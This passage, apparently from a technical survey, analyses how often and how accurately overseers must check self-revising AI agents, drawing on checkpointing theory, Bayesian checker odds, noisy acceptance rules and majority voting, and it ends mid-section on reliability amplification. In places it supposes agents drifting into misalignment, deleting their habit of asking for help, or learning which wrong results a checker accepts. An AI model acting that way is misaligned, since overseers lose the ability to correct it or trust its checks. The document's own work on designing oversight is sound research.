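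The word "unbounded" needs care as well. The chance that the last check was *k* revisions ago is *q* · (1 − *q*)^*k*, and by then the squared error has grown by a factor of about *a*^(2*k*). Below the threshold, the growth outpaces the falling probability, so very rare and very long gaps dominate the average. Censi (2009), in *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations*, used this argument to show that the threshold depends on what one averages. The mean distance, as opposed to the mean-square distance, stays finite whenever *q* exceeds 1 − 1/*a*:

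| Growth factor | Check frequency needed for a finite mean-square distance | For a finite mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.003 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 1.05 | 9.3% | 4.8% |
| 1.1 | 17.4% | 9.1% |
| 1.25 | 36% | 20% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |

The first row uses the growth factor that Rath's simulated agents would imply. If that factor were right, one check every 167 interactions would be just enough.

A designer who cares mainly about a fixed limit can use a third criterion, the probability that the error stays below a chosen bound. Shi, Epstein and Murray (2010) studied this probability in *Kalman Filtering Over a Packet-Dropping Network*. With *a* = 1.1, the typical distance passes ten steps after 17 revisions without a check. The chance of finding the agent in a gap that long is 2.3% at a check frequency of 20% and 6.3% at 15%. The chance changes smoothly between these frequencies, although the threshold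 for the mean square lies between them. The mean square is the better guide if harm rises steeply with distance. The share of time spent past the limit is more useful if harm has a ceiling, for example because the agent controls only one small account.

A guaranteed maximum gap removes the threshold altogether. If a check always comes after *T* revisions, the typical distance stays within *L* as long as

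*T* ≤ ln(1 + (*a*² − 1) · *L*² / *s*²) / (2 · ln *a*).

With the earlier steps of 0.02 and limit of 0.2, a self-reinforcing agent with a growth factor of 1.1 can make 16 revisions between interventions, compared with 100 for the random walk. Doubling the limit to 0.4 would allow the random walk 400 revisions but the self-reinforcing agent only 23. An overseer who suspects this kind of drift should therefore commit to a maximum gap between interventions, not just an average rate.

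### A model without a threshold

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reach a different conclusion. They treat alignment, τ, as a quantity between 0 and 1 that people have to maintain. Let *V* be the share of human time that goes into steering and verification. Let *g* be the "measurability gap", which is how far the range of tasks that agents can do cheaply exceeds the range that people can afford to verify. With η for the sensitivity of alignment to this gap, their equation is

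dτ/d*t* = *V* · (1 − τ) − η · *g* · τ.

Alignment stops changing when the two terms are equal, at

τ = *V* / (*V* + η · *g*).

If η · *g* is 0.4, a verification effort of 0.1 sustains alignment of 20%, and an effort of 0.5 sustains 56%. Any positive effort preserves some alignment, and more effort always preserves more. If verification stops, alignment decays exponentially to zero. Catalini and colleagues call the curve of resting points the "alignment maintenance frontier". It is not a tipping point, because systems move toward it from both above and below. They expect the gap to widen as computing power grows, so a fixed effort would sustain less and less alignment.

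Their result differs from the threshold model's because the two treat drift differently. In their equation, drift removes a fixed fraction of the remaining alignment. As alignment falls, there is less to lose and more to repair, so drift and repair always balance at some level. In the self-reinforcing model, drift is proportional to the existing misalignment. Drift and repair then increase together, and misalignment grows if drift is stronger and shrinks if repair is stronger.

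Their equation is close to the model of one-way faults with random checks. If *p* is η · *g* and *q* is *V*, the misaligned share is *p* / (*p* + *q*), which differs from the earlier formula only by a small term.

A bounded quantity can have a threshold, so the fact that alignment can't fall below zero doesn't by itself explain why their model lacks one. For example, in a hypothetical large group of agents that share a memory, misaligned agents could corrupt aligned ones. If a fraction *m* is misaligned, suppose corruption adds β · *m* · (1 − *m*) to that fraction per unit of time and checks remove *q* · *m*. Misalignment then dies out when *q* is above β, but settles at 1 − *q*/β when *q* is below β, even if it began with a handful of agents.

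Which model to use depends on whether misalignment leads to more misalignment, which is an empirical question. Catalini and colleagues don't measure this, and their curves use illustrative values. It would help to run the test from the previous section, which starts some agents slightly off the reference and checks whether they move further away. Until someone has run it on the system in question, a designer has little reason to rely on the gentler model.

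### The cheapest interval

Checks cost money and attention, so the safest interval is not always the best one. Let a check cost *C*, and let each revision that the agent spends misaligned cost *H*. With one-way faults, the average cost per revision is

*C* / *T* + *H* · *p* · *T* / 2.

Longer intervals reduce the first term and raise the second. The total is lowest where they are equal, which gives

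*T* = √(2*C* / (*H* · *p*)).

Suppose that a check costs $20, a misaligned revision costs $40 and the fault rate is 1%. The cheapest interval is then ten revisions, at a total cost of $4 per revision. Halving or doubling that interval raises the cost to $5, an increase of only 25%. This tolerance helps because nobody will know the fault rate or the cost of a misaligned revision precisely. More reliable agents still need checking more often than one might expect, because the cheapest interval varies with the inverse square root of the fault rate. If faults become a hundred times rarer, the interval grows only tenfold.

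Computer engineers have long used this formula to decide how often a lengthy calculation should save its state. In their version, known as Young's formula, the best interval between saves is √(2*C*μ), where *C* is the time a save takes and μ is the average time between faults. The formula includes a factor of 2 because a fault wastes, on average, half an interval of work. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) notes that this average holds for any statistical distribution of faults.

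*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* derives a similar square-root law for language-model agents that work through a chain of steps. Its interval between checks is shorter by a factor of √2, because an agent that fails a check has to redo the whole segment. The paper also notes that part of the effort of a check must be fixed, such as setting up a test environment or getting to understand a project. If reviewing ten revisions takes ten times as much effort as reviewing one, waiting saves nothing, and the overseer should check after every revision.

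The formula also treats harm as something that accumulates over time and that good work elsewhere can offset. That may be reasonable for an agent that writes slightly worse code when misaligned, but not for one that could delete a hospital's records, because a single misaligned action may do damage that no later check can repair.

### Letting the agent ask for help

Under a fixed schedule, many checks fall on agents that have hardly drifted. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) compared two ways of correcting a quantity that follows a random walk. One reset it to zero at regular times, and the other reset it whenever it reached a set distance from zero. For the same average number of resets, the regular schedule left three times the mean-square error. The advantage of waiting for a deviation was larger when the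 quantity tended to keep moving away from zero and resets were rare.

However, something has to keep measuring the distance. This can work when measuring takes little effort and correcting takes a lot, as when an automatic test runs after every revision and a person steps in only if the result is bad. When no such test exists, the designer may want the agent to decide when it needs attention.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyses an agent of this kind. In each round the agent meets a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, and the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run is the product of these chances. The agent never observes these chances and learns only from the mentor. It aims to be almost as safe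 as the mentor while asking for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

Their first result is that, in the worst case, any agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly avoid one. To prove this, they divide the possible situations into many small sections and make the right action in each unrelated to the others. With more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the risks accumulate over a long run.

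The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent can then follow its best guess about that policy and ask the mentor whenever a situation is too different from those it has already asked about. Plaut and colleagues proved that, as the planned run gets longer, both the total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds spent asking go to zero. The proof assumes what they call local generalization, which means that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

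*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantee to agents that must also do useful work and whose actions permanently change their circumstances. The paper compares the agent with a mentor who started from the same place, so an agent that ruins its prospects in the first round gets no credit for then choosing the best options it has left.

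Human attention can be reduced very little. In the 2025 result, the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question shrinks roughly as *N*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)), where *N* is the length of the run and *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, an agent with a million rounds would ask in about 3% of them if *n* were 1, and in about 53% if *n* were 10. Plaut and colleagues call the bound "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large, and suggest that starting the agent with existing data could improve it considerably. They also assume that the agent measures the similarity of situations perfectly, which amounts to assuming a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has one.

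The agent in these theorems gradually runs out of things to ask because neither its mentor nor its learning method ever changes. A self-revising agent, however, keeps producing new faults as it revises itself. If the fault rate stays constant while the check frequency falls towards zero, the misaligned share can rise towards 100%. A revision can also damage the habit of asking. An agent that has deleted the instruction to ask, or has become confident about the wrong thing, will stay quiet in the cases where its overseer would want to hear from it.

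The algorithms in both papers consult the mentor at random moments as well as in unfamiliar situations. Designers could similarly use the agent's requests for help to deal with unfamiliar tasks and separate checks for drift. They should set the frequency of those checks as if the agent never asked for help.

### Delay between a check and its correction

So far, every correction has been immediate. In practice a reviewer may flag a problem on Monday and an engineer may fix it on Thursday, while the agent continues to revise itself. Let *D* be the number of revisions between a check and the repair that follows it. With one-way faults, a fault waits on average *T*/2 revisions for a check and another *D* for the repair, so the misaligned share is about

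*p* · (*T* / 2 + *D*).

At a fault rate of 1%, with checks every ten revisions and a delay of ten revisions, the share is about 15%. Checking after every revision would reduce it only to about 10.5%, because the delay contributes *p* · *D* however often the overseer checks. Since the delay adds the same expected loss per revision at every checking interval, it does not change which interval is best. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) reports that, for computer errors that stay hidden for a while, Young's formula likewise remains a good approximation when errors are rare, regardless of how long detection takes. The length of the delay does affect which backup is usable, because restoring a copy that the agent saved after the fault would also restore the fault.

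Delay does more damage when drift compounds. In the example that allowed 16 revisions between resets, a delay of ten leaves only six before the check. Delay can also make a correction inadequate if the overseer edits the agent's instructions to cancel the deviation measured at the check, instead of reloading an old version. With a growth factor of 1.1, the deviation more than doubles in eight revisions. A correction that arrives then and cancels only the original amount leaves the agent further from the reference than it was at the check.

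The simplest remedy is to stop the agent from revising itself between a failed check and the repair. Drift in these models depends on revisions rather than elapsed time, so this makes *D* zero even if the repair takes a week. However, existing misalignment can still cause harm. An agent that can still send payments will keep following its faulty instructions when it sends them, so after a serious failure the overseer also has to suspend the agent's actions.

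## How accurate each check must be

Real overseers miss some faults, so the repair rate, *d*, is below 100%. They also sometimes damage an agent that was working properly, so the harmful correction rate, *f*, is above zero. A reviewer who deletes a safety rule because it looks redundant adds to *f*.

### The long-run share with imperfect checks

With one-way faults and random checks, an aligned agent can go wrong in two ways at each revision. The revision causes a fault with probability *p*, or a check follows and does damage, with probability *q* · *f*. A misaligned agent returns to the reference with probability *q* · *d*. If *m* is the share of time the agent spends misaligned, the two flows have to balance in the long run:

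(1 − *m*) · (*p* + *q* · *f*) = *m* · *q* · *d*.

Solving for *m* gives

*m* = (*p* + *q* · *f*) / (*p* + *q* · *f* + *q* · *d*).

This is an approximation because it ignores cases where a fault and a check fall in the same revision. Suppose the fault rate is 1%, the repair rate 80% and the harmful correction rate 1%. The agent is then misaligned about 12% of the time if the overseer checks one revision in ten, and about 2.4% of the time if the overseer checks every revision. For checks after every revision, the exact figures are 2.45% just before each check and 1.47% just after it, so the approximation describes the agent just before a check.

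With a perfect overseer, 9.2% of agents would be misaligned if it checked one revision in ten, and 1% if it checked every revision. With the imperfect overseer, the share is about a third higher when it checks one in ten and more than twice as high when it checks every one. Accuracy therefore makes a larger proportional difference when the overseer checks more often.

As checks become very frequent compared with faults, *p* drops out of the formula and the share approaches a floor:

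*f* / (*f* + *d*).

For this overseer the floor is 0.01 / 0.81, or about 1.2%. Adding a second check after every revision would lower the share just after checking from 1.47% to only 1.27%. No number of further checks would bring it below the floor, because at the floor each round of checking damages as many agents as it repairs.

The following shares all assume a fault rate of 1%:

| Repair rate | Harmful correction rate | Checking one revision in ten | Checking every revision | Floor |
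|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 1% | 12.1% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 80% | 5% | 15.8% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| 40% | 1% | 21.6% | 4.8% | 2.4% |

The overseer in the first row could keep the share at 4.9% while checking only one revision in four, but the overseer in the third row can't match that on any schedule. Extra checks can make up for missed faults, because the next check may find what the last one missed, but not for harmful corrections, because each check is another chance to make one.

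A check lowers the chance that the agent is misaligned only if that chance already exceeds the floor, *f* / (*f* + *d*). One revision after a restart from a trusted copy, the chance is 1%, and a check by the overseer in the second row would raise it to 1.2%. After two revisions, it is 2%, and a check by the same overseer would lower it to 1.4%.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the same arithmetic on language models that correct their own answers, in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025). They measured how often a model fixed a wrong answer and how often it kept a right one. They used a single round of correction to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions fitted well across eight models and eight sets of tasks. They also started Llama3-8B from sets of answers ranging from 0% to 100% correct. Accuracy converged to the same level each time,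 so the set that started fully correct got worse. When they prevented the model from changing right answers, which sets *f* to zero, accuracy rose towards 100%. The models answered fixed questions and no new faults arose between rounds, so the experiments support the floor but not the full formula.

### Why an average repair rate can mislead

The formula assumes that every fault has the same chance of repair at every check. If an overseer always repairs four of five equally common kinds of fault but never notices the fifth, the average repair rate is still 80%. But each revision has a 0.2% chance of introducing a fault of the fifth kind, which is never repaired. Half of all agents will have one by about revision 350, and eventually nearly all will, even if the overseer checks after every revision. A designer therefore needs to know the repair rate for each kind of fault, and the lowest rate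 matters most.

Repair also takes two steps, because the overseer must notice the fault and then fix it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) measured both steps for ten agents that checked their own work on command-line tasks. When a check correctly exposed an error, the agents repaired it 49% of the time on average, with a range of 24% to 76%. About 90% of correct results passed the check, but so did many wrong ones, and only 52% of the results that passed were correct. These averages imply that the agents noticed roughly 60% of wrong results and repaired about 30%. Better detection alone could raise the share repaired to about half at most.

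Harmful corrections also have two steps, a false alarm and a damaging response. The designer can make the second step much safer by having the overseer restore a saved version instead of writing a new fix. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, compared the two methods on an airline's customer-service agent. Restoring the saved prompt returned the agent to its original behaviour, within the normal variation between runs. When a model wrote three replacement prompts without seeing the old one, about 16% more tasks ended differently from the original than chance variation would explain.

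If the overseer responds to an alarm by restoring a saved version, a false alarm loses a useful revision but doesn't introduce a new fault, provided the saved version was aligned. But restoration can't undo what the agent has already done. While the changes Wang and Qi tested were in use, they altered the outcomes of 17% of tasks beyond the normal variation. Nearly as many tasks went from failure to success as from success to failure, so the average success rate hardly changed, and an overseer tracking it would have had little warning.

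### The odds law

An overseer can also check a revision before it takes effect and accept or reject it. The odds that an accepted revision is good depend on two things: the odds before the check, and how much more readily the checker accepts good revisions than bad ones. *Odds Law*, by Hidayet Aksu, states the relation as

odds after acceptance = odds before × (β / α),

where β is the chance that the checker accepts a right result and α the chance that it accepts a wrong one. This is Bayes' rule. It requires that the checker's error rates stay the same however the result was produced.

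In one of their tests, Wang and Qi used a language model to judge 80 runs of the airline agent and compared its verdicts with those of a program that inspected the final state of the database. According to the program, 38 runs had succeeded and 42 had failed. The judge accepted 30 of the successes (β = 79%) and 4 of the failures (α = 9.5%), so the ratio β/α was 8.3. The odds of success rose from 38:42 among all runs to 30:4 among the accepted ones, or from a 48% chance to 88%.

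If 1% of revisions were faulty and a checker had the same ratio for them, the odds that a revision is sound would rise from 99:1 to about 820:1 once the checker accepted it. The fault rate would fall from 1% among all revisions to 0.12% among accepted ones. With no later repair, the chance of at least one fault would still reach 70% after 1,000 accepted revisions.

Each check improves the odds that an accepted result is right if the ratio of the checker's acceptance rate for right results to its rate for wrong ones is above 1. At a ratio of exactly 1, approval carries no information, and adding more such checks doesn't change the odds. Below 1, the checker favours wrong results, so an overseer who knows this can improve the odds by reversing its verdicts.

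Stacking several checks multiplies their ratios if the checks are conditionally independent. This means that among right results, and separately among wrong ones, the verdict of one check gives no clue to the verdict of another. *Odds Law* works through an example in which 55% of results start out right and each check accepts 80% of right results and 20% of wrong ones. The ratio is 4, and requiring every check to accept gives:

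| Checks passed | Chance that the result is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 95.1% |
| 3 | 98.7% |
| 5 | 99.92% |

The number of checks needed grows only with the logarithm of the reliability required. However, a correct result passes all five checks only 33% of the time, so the system discards about two correct results for each one it keeps. For an agent that has to act quickly, this may be worse than the errors.

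Stacked checks have no floor, unlike the repairs in the share formula, because a rejected revision never reaches the agent and can't damage it. But multiplying the checks' ratios fails when the checks rely on the same evidence. All four failures that Wang and Qi's judge accepted were runs of a single task. A second opinion from the same judge on that task would probably have been wrong too, so its ratio, given the first verdict, would have been close to 1.

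The ratio also falls if the agent learns which wrong results the checker accepts and produces more of them, because α rises while β stays the same. The guarantee in *Odds Law* therefore holds only if the ratio stays above 1 even for the worst results an agent could submit. A language model that scores how trustworthy an agent seems may not meet this condition, but a proof checker can, because it rejects false proofs no matter how cleverly someone searched for them.

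The companion paper, *Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026), reproduced the law in a simulation whose checkers behaved as the theory assumes, but did not test it on real checkers. It recommends estimating each checker's ratio from cases where the truth becomes known later, and giving a checker less weight when its ratio drifts towards 1.

### Finding out how good a checker is

A checker with a ratio of 1 can appear to work normally. The platform that Wang and Qi studied used a language model to score sets of training data for diversity. The model's instructions were to lower the score when a few source tasks supplied most of the examples. In the deployed setting, it returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, whatever the imbalance, and reported no error. Larger models given the same inputs did respond to the imbalance.

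Wang and Qi recommend testing a checker by removing the property it is supposed to judge and seeing whether its score changes. Their test took 40 calls. They fixed one checker by replacing its general instruction with a numerical rule that capped the score at 0.10 if one source supplied more than half of the examples.

A single measure of accuracy can also hide the errors that matter. Besides the language-model judge, Wang and Qi tested a program that compared the agent's actions with a list of correct ones. The two checkers scored almost the same on their measure of overall agreement, 0.70 and 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the program accepted 21% of failures, about twice as many as the judge, and its ratio was only about 4. If a bad revision does more harm than a missed improvement, the designer should set a separate limit on false acceptances.

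Showing that a checker meets such a limit takes a lot of evidence. A checker that wrongly accepts 5% of bad cases still has a 4.8% chance of rejecting 59 independent bad cases in a row. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, an overseer therefore needs to see the checker reject about 59 bad cases without an error. Repeated runs of the same case don't count toward this total. Because the judge's four false acceptances all came from one task, Wang and Qi put the upper limit on its false-acceptance rate at about 37%, although the measured rate was about 10%. At 37%, the ratio would be about 2 instead of 8.

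Human reviewers need the same testing, since their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking a computer-use agent. An interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident in their decisions, but it did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

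*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that in a general setting, where proposed changes may refer to the checker itself, no checker that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Perfect checking is possible when the number of proposals is finite and each evaluation has a fixed limit, but it is perfect only by the score being measured.

### Accepting changes on noisy evidence

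Many self-improving agents test each change on a small set of problems and keep it if the score rises. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) calls this greedy acceptance and argues that it fails because the agent applies it repeatedly to the same noisy test. Some useless changes will raise the score by luck, and the agent will keep them.

PACE is an alternative rule that treats each decision as a bet. It runs the old and new versions on the same problems and ignores those where both succeed or both fail. An imaginary bettor starts with one unit and stakes half the current total on the new version each time the two differ. A win multiplies the total by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The rule accepts the change if the total reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the new version is no better, the bet is fair or unfavorable, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds even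 though the test can stop at any moment.

The experiments used small Qwen2.5 models whose weights stayed fixed while a separate model proposed edits to their instructions. The acceptance rules reused 40 problems, and an audit scored every accepted edit on 120 others. An edit counted as false if it did not improve accuracy in the audit, and as harmful if it lowered accuracy.

In the first experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction, so that removing it was a large and known improvement. On school mathematics, averaged over five runs:

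| Model size and rule | Edits accepted per run | False | Harmful | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | 57 points |
| 1.5 billion parameters, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 points |
| 3 billion parameters, greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 54 points |
| 3 billion parameters, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 points |

With the larger model, greedy acceptance did well in some runs and badly in others, so five runs are too few to establish the 20-point difference in its average gain. A simpler paired test with a fixed number of problems did as well as PACE here. The main benefit seems to come from comparing both versions on the same problems and requiring strong evidence, while the betting rule reduces the amount of testing needed.

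The second experiment had no planted instruction and let the models' answers vary at random. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 edits per run, and the audit found 72% to 100% of them false. The smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. PACE accepted at most one edit in three runs at each model size.

A false edit adds to the risk of drift even if it leaves accuracy unchanged, because every accepted edit is a revision that could cause a fault the test problems don't reveal. An agent that makes 15 such revisions takes that risk 15 times without becoming more accurate.

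PACE misses small improvements. When ZayxShawn planted a milder handicap, worth about 18 points, PACE recovered 14 of them. Greedy acceptance recovered all 18, but 17% of its edits were false. PACE's guarantee applies to each proposed change separately, so if an agent proposes 200 useless changes, PACE could accept up to ten on average. It also measures only success on the test problems, so it will accept an edit that improves mathematics but removes the habit of reporting mistakes.

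According to *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), a system can keep improving safely only if its false-acceptance rates add up to a finite total over an unlimited run and it still accepts good changes. Any constant false-acceptance rate, however small, breaks the first condition. A checker that becomes ever stricter can meet that condition but may end up rejecting nearly everything. These conditions concern only acceptance. If overseers can also find and repair faults later, a constant rate leads to the misaligned share given by the first formula in this section, which is limited but stays above zero.

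### Setting a target and paying for it in deferrals

Instead of fixing how strict the overseer is, the designer can choose a tolerable rate of bad outcomes and let the strictness adjust. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, built a system of this kind. The agent proposes several actions, one of which is a cautious default, and rates how useful each would be. Weaker AI overseers then score the actions. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of the default, and the system picks the action with the highest value of

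usefulness − λ · penalty.

The strictness, λ, changes after every action:

new λ = old λ + η · (loss − target).

The loss is 1 if the action turned out badly and 0 if it didn't, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 5%, one bad outcome raises λ by as much as 19 good ones lower it, so the rate of bad outcomes tends towards one in 20. If λ is high enough, the system always chooses the default. Overman and Bayati use this to prove that the long-run rate can't exceed the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

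The test of the method used 300 real software problems. In the version that recorded deferrals, each problem came with three patches and the option to defer. The patch rated most useful had a 30% chance of containing a deliberate security flaw, and the other two had no deliberate flaws. Five overseers, each a smaller model than the agent, looked for different kinds of trouble.

| Target | Flawed patches accepted, as a share of all problems | Problems deferred | Flawed patches blocked |
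|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.3% | 66% | 79% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 47% | 63% |
| 15% | 15.7% | 34% | 46% |
| 20% | 19.5% | 21% | 33% |

The system stayed close to its targets, but with a 5% target it deferred on two problems out of three. Only about 30% of the problems included a flawed patch, so in at least a third of all cases it deferred when no patch was flawed. A perfect overseer would never have had to defer, because every problem had an honest patch. The lost autonomy therefore results from using overseers who can't reliably tell good patches from bad ones.

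A more realistic version measured how much caution reduced the share of problems the agent solved. The overseers saw only four random files from each project, and the most thorough patch had a 50% chance of carrying a flaw. With no oversight, the agent solved 29.0% of the problems, and 55.0% of the patches it submitted were flawed. Always choosing the least thorough patch, which was honest, solved 12.0%. With a target flaw rate of 5%, the actual rate was exactly 5.0% and the agent solved 14.3%, so the overseers recovered only a small part of the drop from 29.0% to 12.0%.

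Less reward was lost elsewhere. In one text-based game with moral choices, a target of 15% cut violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. In another, a target of 10% cut them from 30.0% to 8.2% and kept 76% of the reward.

The guarantee depends on learning the true outcome of each action. This was easy in the software tests because the experimenters had planted the flaws. Overman and Bayati show that random errors in this feedback average out over time, but consistent errors don't. If later audits found only half of the flawed patches, the system would hold the observed rate of flawed patches at 5% while the true rate settled near 10%. Weak overseers can meet a strict target, but only if someone eventually gets unbiased information about which actions were bad.

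Overman and Bayati also acknowledge that a method for controlling long-run rates is not well suited to very rare catastrophes. The system becomes stricter only after something has gone wrong. In the games, λ started at zero, so the overseers' scores couldn't restrain the agent until after its first violation.

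## Combining several unreliable overseers by vote

When a single overseer is not accurate enough, a designer can ask several and follow the majority. If three overseers each give a wrong verdict with probability *x*, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when two or three of them err. The chance of this is

3 · *x*² · (1 − *x*) + *x*³ = 3*x*² − 2*x*³.

Overseers who each err 10% of the time err together 2.8% of the time in threes and 0.9% in fives. The same arithmetic works against overseers who are wrong more often than right:

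| Error rate of each overseer | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% | 0.00003% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 29% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 71% |

*Cognitive Cells* (2026) calls the Condorcet jury theorem one of the oldest quantitative results on collective capability. Under the theorem, as a group of independent voters grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right if each voter is right more than half the time, and almost certain to be wrong if each is right less than half the time. When individual accuracy is only slightly above one half, adding voters reduces the error slowly. Independent overseers who each err 40% of the time need a panel of about 130 to bring the majority's error down to 1%.

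A panel can be better than chance on most faults and worse than chance on the subtle ones. Take three overseers who vote on whether to correct an agent. Each supports a needed correction only 40% of the time and a harmful one 1% of the time. A majority of them makes needed corrections even less often than one overseer would, but it almost never makes harmful ones. The designer could instead correct the agent whenever any of the three raises an alarm. With a fault rate of 1%, the formula for the misaligned share from the previous section gives:

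| Rule | Needed corrections made | Harmful corrections made | Misaligned share, checking one revision in ten | Misaligned share, checking every revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 40% | 1% | 21.6% | 4.8% |
| Majority of three | 35% | 0.03% | 22.2% | 2.8% |
| Any one of three | 78% | 3% | 14.2% | 4.8% |

The majority rule works best when checks are frequent, because later checks catch many of the faults it misses. When checks are rare, acting on a single alarm works better. Errors shared by the overseers would weaken the panel under either rule.

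### When the vote itself can fail

Whoever or whatever combines a panel's verdicts can also make mistakes. John von Neumann allowed for this in his threshold theorem, which he presented in *Probabilistic Logics*, lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he had guessed that such a result was possible because animal brains manage long chains of computation with noisy components.

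His basic component takes three inputs and outputs the majority, but with probability *e* it outputs the opposite. The output is therefore wrong if the majority is wrong and the component works, or if the majority is right and the component fails. Adding the two chances gives the error after one round:

new *x* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*) · (3*x*² − 2*x*³).

However good the voters are, the error rate of the combined decision can't fall below *e*. In a panel where a chairperson reads three reports and announces a decision, *e* is the chance that the chairperson gets the majority view wrong. If that chance is 10%, the panel is wrong at least 10% of the time.

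In a long computation, the output of one vote becomes an input to the next, so von Neumann asked what happens over many rounds. It helps to follow the right answer's lead over chance, *u* = 1/2 − *x*. Rewriting the formula in terms of *u* gives

new *u* = (1 − 2*e*) · (1.5 − 2*u*²) · *u*.

A perfect vote multiplies a small lead by almost 1.5, and failures of the vote then shrink it by the factor 1 − 2*e*. The lead can grow only if 1.5 · (1 − 2*e*) is greater than 1, which requires *e* to be below 1/6, or about 16.7%. At or above that value, every round shrinks the lead, and the error goes to one half wherever it started. Below it, an error that starts under one half settles at

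*x* = (1 − √((1 − 6*e*) / (1 − 2*e*))) / 2.

| Chance that a vote fails | Error after many rounds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03% |
| 5% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 15% | 31% |
| 20% | 50% |

When *e* is 10%, voting raises an initial error of 10% to 12.2% after one round and 13.3% after two, before it settles near 15%. When *e* is 20%, the same starting error rises to 22% after one round and 42% after ten. If *e* is 10% and the error starts above 50%, the wrong majority sustains itself and the error settles near 85%.

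Von Neumann's argument showed that repeated three-way votes fail once each component errs with probability 1/6. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (Hajek and Weller, 1991) proved that no other arrangement of three-input components tolerates more noise, at least for formulas, which are circuits where each component's output feeds only one other component. In a formula with enough inputs, information about at least one input must pass through many layers to reach the output, and at these noise levels no three-input component preserves it better than a majority vote. If each component fails with probability 1/6 or more, that information shrinks towards zero as the layers increase. Below 1/6, the paper showed how to build, for any yes-or-no function, a formula whose chance of error stays below one half by a fixed margin.

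This positive result assumes that components fail independently and at exactly the rate *e*, a condition Hajek and Weller call "reliably unreliable". If *e* is only an upper limit on the failure rate, they place the critical value between 8.4% and 16.7%. The proof also doesn't cover circuits that use one output in several places. The 1/6 limit applies to the voting step, so it isn't an accuracy target for the overseers, who can start with any error rate below one half.

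Votes with more inputs tolerate a higher failure rate because they amplify a small lead more. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, found the exact limit on the failure rate of each component in a formula, for any odd number of inputs per component. The limit is 23.3% for five inputs and 27.1% for seven.

For an oversight panel, *e* may be easy to reduce, because a short program can count yes-or-no votes almost perfectly. Getting enough independent verdicts is harder, since two rounds of three-way voting need nine and ten rounds need 59,049. Von Neumann's first construction roughly tripled the number of components for each extra step in the longest chain of operations, and he called it impractical. His later design carried each signal on a bundle of many lines and shuffled the lines between votes, so that lines with a common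 origin would not enter the same vote.

A majority vote also requires every voter to answer the same question. If three inputs carry different information, an error in any one can spoil the result, and the chance of a wrong output can be as high as *e* + 3*x*. A working machine has to combine different information as well as compare copies, so von Neumann needed much more reliable components. His rigorous proof required *e* to be below 0.73%, and keeping the final error at 2% required an *e* of 0.41%.

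Overseers who check different parts of an agent's work therefore need a different method. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) analyses tasks made of many small claims linked by tests. If a test of revisions 1 and 2 passes, both are sound. If a test of revisions 1, 2 and 3 then fails, revision 3 must be faulty, even if nobody checked it directly. Reliability in this kind of task depends on which claims each test covers, whereas the pattern of communication hardly matters when independent agents vote on one answer. The theory allows for tests that time out or return nothing, but it assumes that no test gives a wrong result, a condition that few overseers of an agent's aims could meet.

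### Outvoting a misaligned agent

Agents that propose actions can all be right and still disagree, so a simple vote may produce no majority. Paul Christiano designed reliability amplification to try to make redundancy work in this situation. He meant it to follow each step that combines weaker agents into a stronger one, because if ten decisions each go wrong 1% of the time, their combination goes wrong almost 10% of the time.

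In his model, each agent drawn is adversarial with probability ε and aligned otherwise. The procedure draws three agents, which talk for a while and then each propose an action. Each agent votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the procedure picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

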